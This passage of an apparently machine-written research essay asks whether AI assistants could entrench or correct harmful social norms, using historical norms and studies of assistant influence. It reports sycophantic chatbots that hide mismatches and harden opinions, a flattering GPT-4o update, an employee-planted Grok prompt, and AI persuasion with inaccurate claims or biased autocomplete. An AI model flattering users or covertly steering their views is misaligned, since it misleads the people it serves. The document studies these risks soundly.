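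The researchers also describe a "trust trap". People in the model rely on an assistant when its picture matches their values, whether or not those values suit present conditions. After a sudden change, user and assistant can both be out of date and still agree, so the user sees no reason to rely on it less. An assistant that flatters its user makes this worse by hiding any mismatch. But in the basic equations, the pull that holds a person's values back stays the same however much they use the assistant. The trap therefore leads people to delegate tasks to an outdated assistant without strengthening that pull.

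The basic model also describes a delay rather than permanent lock-in. In one simulation, conditions changed abruptly and the run ended 120 steps later. Users with a weak pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull of 0.5 seemed stuck. With the default settings, the equations imply that by the end of the run, about 6 percent of the gap between users' values and the best ones would remain under the weak pull, and more than a third under the strong one. Both gaps would keep shrinking, because the assistant's picture of the user eventually becomes accurate and the pull disappears. The model's only equilibrium is one where the user holds the best values, whereas the foot-binding example also had a worse equilibrium in which families could stay indefinitely.

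In an extension of the model by Tomašev and colleagues, developers also train the assistant toward fixed values of their own, which can keep values away from that point. The assistant's picture then settles somewhere between the user's values and the developers', and the pull never disappears. If the assistant moves toward both at the same rate, a user with the default settings ends up halfway between the best values and the developers'. Values stay in place here because the alignment target does not change, and the effect would end if the developers changed it.

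All of this assumes that each environment has a best set of values and that experience leads people toward it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that a pull toward past values could then protect people. Assistants with this pull might have slowed both the spread of foot-binding and its abandonment.

### How 42 took over

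Programmers' choice of random seed is a real example of an arbitrary choice spreading alongside AI use. Programs that rely on random numbers often start from a chosen number, called a seed, so that others can repeat the results. Programmers generally consider the choice of seed unimportant. Many already used 42 before AI assistants became common, as a reference to a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

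In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) tracked the use of 42 as a random seed on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about 42 percent of the submissions that set a seed used 42. By May 2026, 91.9 percent did.

The share's monthly rise roughly quadrupled, from 0.31 percentage points to about 1.23. Burtch writes that it roughly tripled to 0.92, but in his regression table 0.92 is the amount by which the monthly rise increased. The later figures support this reading. Starting from 42 percent, three and a half years at 1.23 points a month would bring the share to about 94 percent, close to the observed share, while 0.92 points a month would bring it to only about 81 percent.

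The timing suggests that AI assistants were responsible, and Burtch found somewhat more direct evidence. He trained a program to recognize code comments that read as if a language model had written them. He then compared submissions with others by the same person and with others in the same contest. Those with the most AI-like comments were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than those with the least. This correlation doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, because people may turn to AI for the kinds of code in which 42 is already common.

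Burtch compared the rest of the code in 61,565 submissions to 285 contests, by its wording and by its approach to the problem. The wording became more alike, especially in routine parts such as variable names and the commands for loading data. He found no significant convergence in approach, and contestants' use of machine-learning algorithms stayed as varied as before.

Approaches may still have converged somewhat. On one of Burtch's two measures, the diversity of approaches could have fallen as fast as the diversity of wording, given the margin of error. On the same measure, contests with more AI-like comments also had slightly more similar approaches. The other measure shows no sign of a decline in diversity.

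The spread of 42 is consistent with a feedback loop. The number was common in code that people had written, so models learned to suggest it, and their suggestions made it more common in the code available for training later models. Burtch did not test whether that code influenced later models, and 42 could have spread just as much if every model had learned only from code written before 2022.

The number 42 is also probably no longer a convention in the strict sense. A programmer who accepts it from an assistant is not following other programmers and would lose nothing by using 7 instead. No one has to wait for others to switch, so AI developers could probably end the habit by training their models to suggest other numbers.

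Burtch attributes the pattern to which choices people leave to the assistant. A Kaggle contestant may tell it which algorithm to use but not which random seed, so the algorithms stay varied and the seeds converge. If the same holds for values, people's values should converge first where they do not think to state a preference. Someone who asks for a draft of school rules may specify the punishments for cheating but leave the assistant to decide whether the rules stress obedience or fairness. Burtch adds that people may also leave the larger choices to an assistant they think knows better. Kaggle contestants have a reason not to, because they can win by finding an approach that others missed, but few people are rewarded for having unusual values.

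## Whether AI assistants correct or deepen misjudged opinion

An AI assistant can weaken or strengthen a norm without changing anyone's values, by changing what people think others want. In Riyadh, men who learned how many others supported women working became more likely to sign their wives up for a job service. A husband who asks an assistant what other men think could get an answer closer to the truth than his own guess, or further from it.

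### How assistants could push guesses either way

An AI assistant could correct someone who misjudges what others think by giving them survey results. People may also tell a chatbot views that they would not state in public and that no survey has recorded. Developers could in principle count these views and publish the totals.

If the husband is corrected in a private chat rather than by a public announcement, he learns that most men approve but not whether the other men know it too. This matters little when he can act alone, but separate chats would not be enough for families who have to change together, as in the foot-binding example.

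An assistant could also worsen people's guesses about what others think, because it learned largely from what people were willing to write in public. Suppose 30 of 100 villagers support a custom and 70 privately reject it. Each supporter writes one post in its favor. Of the 70 opponents, 14 write one post each against it, 14 write one each praising it to look respectable, and 42 write nothing. That makes 44 posts in favor and 14 against, so 76 percent of the posts support a custom that 70 percent of the villagers reject. If an assistant trained on these posts tells everyone that the custom is popular, and half of the 14 critics start praising it instead, the share of posts in favor rises to 88 percent. An anonymous poll would reveal the opposition, but there may be no poll about a custom that people are afraid to discuss.

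Assistants also tend to agree with their users. A supporter of the custom may become more confident that his view is normal. An opponent may feel encouraged, but if she complains to the assistant instead of a friend, the friend doesn't learn that she objects. Saudi men who seldom discussed women's work underestimated other men's support for it far more than men who discussed it often.

### The bias toward respectable answers

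Language models seem to overstate how many people hold respectable views. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models answer ten survey questions as 5,441 invented Americans, whose ages, races, politics and other traits were distributed like those of respondents to a national election survey. On sensitive subjects, the models' answers leaned more toward the socially approved option than the real respondents' answers did. Rewording the questions in neutral, third-person terms helped with two of the models, but most of the gains may not extend beyond the questions tested.

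On every question that had a socially approved answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so the study can't fully separate a bias toward respectable answers from a political slant. The bias also doesn't have to come from public text. *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (Sinacola, Pachot and Petit, 2025) found that models predicted survey answers better without their censorship mechanisms, especially for underrepresented groups. Training that stops a model from voicing offensive opinions may also make it worse at estimating how many people hold them.

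Whether this bias does harm depends on which way people already misjudge opinion. A model that exaggerated support for women's work would have moved most of the men in Riyadh closer to the truth, though only by luck. In the Bangladeshi villages, where fewer than half approved of wives working outside the home, it would have misled people about their neighbors' views.

Language models can also distort the research that assistants might cite. Researchers now use models to sort large numbers of posts by the opinions they express. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that models can fail in opposite ways on hate speech, pushing conclusions about public discourse in opposite directions.

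### What people tell a chatbot

*Disclose with Care* (2026) used chatbots to interview 188 people about a sensitive topic and confirmed that people overshare in such interviews. The transcripts contained less identifying information after participants edited them with the help of an AI tool.

But revealing personal details is different from admitting an unpopular opinion, and people may not confide more in a chatbot than in a person. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) describes three small experiments in which the same people answered personal questions from a human, a robot and a voice assistant. According to *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025), such comparisons found no significant difference in the topics people chose. The robot and the voice assistant followed scripts, so people might open up more to a modern chatbot. People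 could also raise the same topics with each listener but be franker with one.

There is some evidence that chatbots take the place of human company. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less interaction with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. The study is about companionship, so it doesn't show that people take their doubts about a norm to a chatbot instead of a friend.

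### Whether raters hide their views

A model could also learn what people privately think from the raters who judge its answers, if they rate honestly. Some have reason not to, since paid raters may expect their employer to check their work. The project described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told its 3,603 raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company or others might value. The paper notes that raters often have to apply an external rubric instead, in which case their ratings may reveal little about their own values.

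People behave differently when they know an AI system will learn from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when this cost them money. They kept doing so after they learned the training had ended. These players seem to have been teaching the AI how they thought people should behave, rather than hiding a view.

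Many ratings may not express a settled view. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between pieces of text, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that in 18.6 percent of cases, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful.

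Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether raters give the same answer at different times and to different wordings. This would catch careless raters but not raters who carefully hide their views, because someone who always gives the respectable answer is consistent. A better test would compare ratings that an employer can trace to a person with anonymous ratings.

### Chatbots that agree

The evidence that agreeable chatbots harden opinions is mixed. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people changed their ratings of an opinion in about 37 percent of discussions. This share did not differ significantly between more and less flattering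 chatbots, but the net direction of the changes did. These results concern people's own opinions, and someone can become surer of a view without thinking that more people share it.

Users may also avoid an assistant that contradicts them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less when it opposed their views than when it was balanced or reinforced them. One participant distrusted the opposing chatbot because it "changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once".

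A user who doubts one assistant may ask another and be persuaded if the two agree, even if both learned from much the same text. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that a majority of AI agents changed people's opinions faster on informative tasks than on normative ones. The number of neighbors who approve of a custom is a factual matter, so assistants that all repeat the same wrong figure could be convincing.

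### Predicting misjudged support in 125 countries

Powdthavee and Geiger tested whether language models can predict how people misjudge one another, using the 125-country survey about giving income to fight global warming. In the average country, people's guesses of the share willing to give were 28.7 percentage points below the share who said they were willing. The researchers asked four models to predict the average guess in each country, giving them anything from the country's name alone to a full set of facts about its people, economy and climate, including the share who were willing. The table shows the models' average errors in percentage points.

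| Model | Country's name only | Name and share willing | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.8 |

Being given the share who were willing helped Claude and Llama, but it made GPT and Gemini less accurate because they gave it too much weight. When given all the data, GPT and Gemini estimated the average gap at only about 15 and 14 points. An ordinary regression did about as well as Claude, with an error of 4.8, although it was first fitted to the real guesses in four-fifths of the countries. All four models made larger errors in poorer countries and in those where fewer people use the internet. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current assistants.

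Claude may have remembered some of the results, because its training data extended past the survey's publication. Powdthavee and Geiger think the models mostly reasoned from the data they received, and point out that Gemini had the most recent training data and did worst. That explanation fits less well with one of their checks, in which replacing the true share of willing people with a misleading one raised Claude's error by only 0.8 points. A model that relied heavily on that number should have made much larger errors.

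To correct a user's estimate of public opinion, an assistant has to know how many people actually support something. The models' predictions were most accurate when the researchers supplied that number and the models only had to predict how far people would misjudge it. Such predictions could help campaigners decide where to run a survey or publish its results. But no one in the study was given a prediction or a correction, so it can't show whether either would change anyone's mind.

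### From prediction to correction

Even accurate information about others' views may change little. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, which Geiger also worked on, found that people in 11 countries underestimated how many others held pro-climate views by 7.5 to 20.8 points. Giving them the correct figures was "largely ineffective". It may have made them slightly more willing to voice their own views, but the effect was too small to rule out zero.

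A conversation might correct misjudged opinion better than a number does. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. In one study, Democrats initially thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly shopping, when the average Republican mildly supported it. After ten minutes of conversation, both parties' estimates of each other were more accurate by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale.

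The chatbots were also inaccurate. The one playing a Republican scored 3.1 on the five-point scale, while real Republicans averaged 3.7, but its score was still closer to the real average than the Democrats' guesses were. An inaccurate source can therefore help people whose own estimates are less accurate. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

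Another of their studies measured behavior. The researchers randomly assigned 1,069 people to discuss immigration with a chatbot representing the other party or to debate cats versus dogs with a nonpolitical one. Participants then chose whether to spend three minutes talking to a real member of the other party or reflecting on their own death. After the political chat, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent after the nonpolitical chat.

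This is a modest effect on a choice people made right after the chat. Corrected beliefs may not explain it, because a language model that rated the chats scored the political chatbot as friendlier and more empathic than the one that discussed pets. In a separate study, Democrats felt about 10 points warmer toward Republicans on a 100-point scale immediately after a political chat, but only about 1 point warmer a week later. All these people were learning about their opponents, not about the group whose norms they follow.

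A chatbot's reputation also affects how well it persuades people. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a chatbot that tried to correct their misconceptions. Those who saw it as politically biased were harder to persuade. A man whose assistant tells him that his neighbors support women working may likewise dismiss the claim if he thinks the assistant favors women working.

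### Groups that deliberate through an AI

An AI mediator could reveal private views to a whole group at once. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine. Participants write down their opinions, one language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. Participants then criticize a draft, and the system revises it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements, which also took account of dissenting views. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that the study was large and British, and that it compared the AI's statements with those of human mediators.

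People who tell the AI mediator what they would not tell the group may find that many others agree with them. But participants' preference for the AI's statements does not show that they were more open with it, or that they learned what the others privately thought.

A statement that everyone accepts may even create a new misunderstanding. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by Tessler and colleagues, defines "common ground" as claims people accept for the sake of the conversation, whether or not they believe them. Someone who accepted a statement to keep the discussion moving might assume that the others believed it. The follow-up also discusses statements that describe where the group disagrees, which would make this mistake less likely.

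*Habermolt* proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, because reading and replying take time. A representative can only express a hidden objection if its user has told it about one, and people who delegate the discussion have fewer chances to hear one another's doubts.

### An experiment modeled on the Saudi study

We lack evidence on whether an assistant changes what people believe about their own group, and whether they then act differently. Researchers could adapt the Riyadh experiment by asking people anonymously for their own views, paying them for accurate guesses about the others' views, and randomly assigning them to one of four conditions.

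| Condition | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Chat with an assistant about something else | Baseline |
| The researchers show the true figure | Whether the truth changes behavior |
| An assistant with the survey results reports them | Whether an assistant can deliver the correction |
| An ordinary assistant, without the results, discusses the subject | Whether everyday use improves or worsens guesses |

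The experiment should cover one subject on which people underestimate support for the respectable view and one on which they overestimate it. Otherwise, an assistant that always exaggerates that support could seem to be correcting mistakes. Participants should then make a choice with real consequences, such as signing up for a job service, and the researchers should check records months later to see what they did.

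Such a study would need about 380 people in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in sign-ups like the one in Riyadh, from 23 to 32 percent, at the usual level of significance. If an assistant's correction worked only half as well as the researchers' own, detecting the difference between the two would take about 1,600 people in each condition.

People may voice dissent to an assistant instead of to each other, but a single chat can't reveal whether this happens. To test it, researchers could give some neighborhoods free access to an assistant several months before others. During those months, they would record how often people in both groups discussed a norm with friends and how accurately they guessed their neighbors' views of it. If assistants deepen misjudgment in this way, people with early access should discuss the norm less and guess less accurately, even if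 the assistant never gave anyone a false figure about public opinion.

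## Where human norms fail as models of AI-shaped values

Thousands of families kept foot-binding going with nobody in charge, whereas a chatbot's answers come from a company that can change them for every user at once. This and several other differences affect how likely AI systems are to keep harmful values in a stable equilibrium.

### Central control

Edicts against foot-binding failed partly because a family that obeyed alone still faced prospective in-laws who wanted brides with bound feet. An AI developer can change its model without waiting for anyone else to change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users too much. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, by the independent researcher Wu (2026), recounts that OpenAI reversed the update.

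The same control makes a bad default easier to create. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, follows standing instructions called a system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that a new version in July 2025 instructed Grok to assume that some media information is biased. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under different versions of the prompt. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by July 11 the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left. xAI could change Grok's answers within days, but not always in the direction Musk wanted.

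A single person can also change an AI's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that in May an employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt. Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled the change.

Users sometimes resist changes to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, protests led it to restore the old model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 of the protest posts. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described depending on it, for example at work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how most users felt, but they do show that a small group can delay a change.

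Central control makes a bad equilibrium less likely to last, provided the developer recognizes the problem and wants to fix it. But a new model does not change what people already expect of one another. If assistants had taught parents to prize obedience, parents might keep criticizing lenient neighbors after the assistants stopped teaching this.

### Persuasion and hidden dissent

Cascades that overturn a norm depend on people who privately reject it. Fear keeps these people quiet without changing their opinions, but a persuasive AI system could change what they think. In Kuran's example of ten potential protesters, persuading the second person to accept the norm would have limited the protest to one person.

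Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI systems change minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted about something nonpolitical.

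| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 13.9 points |

The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. When the researchers limited one system to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

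Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person. Suppose 70 of 100 villagers privately reject a custom, and an AI system argues for it with all 70 and persuades them at the same 48 percent rate. About 34 would change sides, leaving 36 opponents, and a secret ballot that day would show a majority for the custom.

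Most of the effect wore off, however. Five to ten months later, the average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the villagers' conversions faded at the same rate, only about 5 of the 34 would last, and opponents would again be the majority. Repeated conversations could have more lasting effects. If each added a lasting 1.9 points, seven would together produce about the same shift as one conversation does at first. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk with AI.

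The experiment also favored persuasion. The debaters had picked proposals they expected to argue well, and the AI systems had instructions to persuade. People may hold more firmly to customs they grew up with, and an ordinary assistant is not usually trying to change their minds.

Subtler influence can also change attitudes. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, had people write about social issues with an AI tool that gave deliberately biased autocomplete suggestions. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes moved toward the position the suggestions favored, and most did not notice the bias. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the topics.

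Persuasion could equally turn people against a harmful custom. Which way it pushes depends largely on the positions developers let their models argue for, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this gives developers power even if everyone has equal access to the models. If most assistants favor a bad value, persuasion makes the equilibrium more likely and harder to end, because it leaves no hidden majority of opponents for a campaign to reveal.

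### Comparison with other societies

Reformers in China could point out that the rest of the world did not bind feet. If people everywhere relied on one family of models, they would have fewer outside examples to point to. Having several developers might not help much. According to The Decoder, the version of Grok sold to businesses, without xAI's public instructions, gave political answers similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is weak evidence, because similar answers to 41 questions need not reflect a shared mistake.

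Burtch found that in programming contests with more similar submissions, scores fell further between the public ranking and the private one. He suggests that contestants had collectively fitted their programs too closely to the visible data. The finding is only a correlation, but it illustrates how a group can share a weakness without noticing it until conditions change.

AI can also give people outside comparisons. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that AI advice may increase diversity by showing people alternatives they would not otherwise consider. For example, a girl in an isolated village could ask an assistant whether girls elsewhere undergo genital cutting. The loss of outside comparison therefore makes bad values more likely to survive mainly when the models themselves have spread them. Assistants may make older, harmful local customs less likely to survive.

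### What keeps a default in place

On Mackie's account, foot-binding benefited a family because other families demanded it. An AI default persists because it is convenient to accept, developers train models on answers people liked, and the product sells. Someone who dislikes her assistant's outlook can rewrite its answers or try another assistant without waiting for her neighbors to do the same, so people are less likely to be stuck with a value they reject.

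A harmful value may be more likely to last if users like it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o partly because some paying customers preferred its warmth, and OpenAI (2026) says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If users like a value that harms other people, or that harms the users themselves only after many years, ratings and sales will give a developer little reason to remove it. Such a value would be closer to foot-binding on the handwork account, in which parents chose the custom and benefited from it while their daughters suffered.

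Revenue figures do not show which qualities of a model people pay for. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22 percent on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was a new flagship model, so people may have paid for its abilities rather than its manner.

### Whether people delegate values

Values could converge as Kaggle's random seeds did if people leave them to the assistant.

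In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and Wan (2026) examined 73,093 Reddit posts by users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own. These users expressed values mostly when discussing cost, access and oversight, rather than the agent's output. They were usually satisfied with the output and mostly dissatisfied with supervising the agent. They clearly wanted to control how it ran, but affordability and ease of review are practical values, and the study doesn't show whether people would let an agent decide what is fair.

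People seem more cautious about letting machines make moral decisions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people were reluctant to delegate morally important decisions that affect others. In its own experiment, participants could choose among three AI advisors for six tasks or decline AI help. Without the option to decline, a preference for one advisor could be mistaken for willingness to delegate.

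People can also delegate a value without meaning to. *The social consequences of AI delegation* warns that users who take an answer as neutral information may unknowingly adopt the values in it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) lists signs that users are handing over judgment, such as repeatedly asking an AI system "Am I a good person?" or having it write personal messages to a partner. The list doesn't show how common these behaviors are.

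Delegation therefore makes a bad value equilibrium more likely, even if people keep openly moral decisions for themselves.

### Speed and records

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, which Wu calculates is a record, excluding the original ChatGPT model. At that pace, ChatGPT would have about 20 defaults in the 25 years between a mother's childhood and her daughter's. Some models are retired sooner. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives March 11, 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-5.1, the successor to GPT-5. That is only about seven months after GPT-5 launched.

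Replacing models frequently gives developers more chances to correct a mistake, but it also speeds up the feedback loop. If each model learns from people the last one influenced, 20 cycles could take place in a single human generation.

Good records make a bad equilibrium easier to notice. The New York Times could recreate earlier versions of Grok from their old prompts, but researchers studying a Ming dynasty norm can't go back and question the mothers who followed it. Researchers can also test whether users are right about how a model has changed. After users complained that GPT-4o's successors were cold, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared successive GPT models and found that empathy was not what had changed.

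But outsiders can audit only what a company keeps available. According to Wu, OpenAI has released no fixed copy of GPT-4o more recent than the one from November 2024. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, so an auditor who tested GPT-4o might miss the most important answers.

Better measurement may not improve forecasts. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that AI makes a culture easier to describe but harder to predict, because the systems that describe it also change it. On balance, speed and records make a bad equilibrium less likely to last unnoticed, but only if developers preserve old models and give outsiders access to them.

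### What carries over

The historical cases could still be instructive if AI defaults also come to depend on other people's expectations. Suppose a default does each user 3 units of harm and switching assistants does them 2. Everyone who recognizes the harm will switch. Now suppose employers, schools and friends come to expect everyone to use the same assistant, so that leaving does a further 2*p* units of harm, where *p* is the share of other people who still use it. When everyone uses it, the first person to leave would suffer 4 units of harm to avoid 3, so nobody leaves. Once more than half have left, leaving does less than 3 units of harm and the rest follow. The default is now an unendorsed equilibrium much like the marriage convention.

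*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses game theory to describe a similar outcome, in which users stay in an arrangement with shrinking benefits because leaving is difficult. This scenario is plausible but has not been observed. Leaving a model can be difficult in practice, though. Some of the protesters Lai studied had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it. They wanted to keep the model, but people who wanted to leave one would face the same difficulty.

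Users who dislike a default but never change it can also look satisfied. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. GPT-4o was no longer the default by then, so this figure reflects habit as well as preference.

AI writing assistance can also obscure people's views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote about political issues with and without AI help. The help distorted how their views came across, and the researchers trained models to reduce this distortion. If neighbors know one another's opinions mainly from AI-assisted posts, they may misjudge those opinions even when everyone has tried to be honest.

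### The cases ranked as precedents

A useful precedent needs both good evidence that people privately rejected the norm and a mechanism that could also work through an AI system. The cases rank as follows on these two standards.

| Rank | Case | What could carry over to AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on women's work in Saudi Arabia | People misjudge others' views, and the truth can change what they do | A similar correction did little among students |
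| 2 | Infibulation in Somalia | A severe harm can persist while people overestimate its support | Most families moved to a milder form that many approve of |
| 3 | Campus drinking | Private views can drift toward an imagined norm | The evidence is fragile, and many students were comfortable with drinking |
| 4 | Foot-binding | Nobody wants to be the first to leave | The mothers' private views are unknown, and households may have profited |
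| 5 | Dueling | A man may follow a norm he condemns to protect his reputation | Few duelists left evidence of private rejection, and dueling may have benefited those who fought |

The Saudi case ranks first because an assistant could easily give people a false picture of what others think, or correct a false picture they already have. Many families want genital cutting, so the practice as a whole would rank lower than infibulation.

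Campus drinking would rank higher with stronger evidence that students changed their own views to match what they wrongly believed others thought, because persuasive AI might have a similar effect on people who privately disagree. Foot-binding is the most dramatic case, but it ranks low because most users can still change assistants without anyone else's cooperation. If schools and employers began to require a particular assistant, foot-binding would become a much better precedent.
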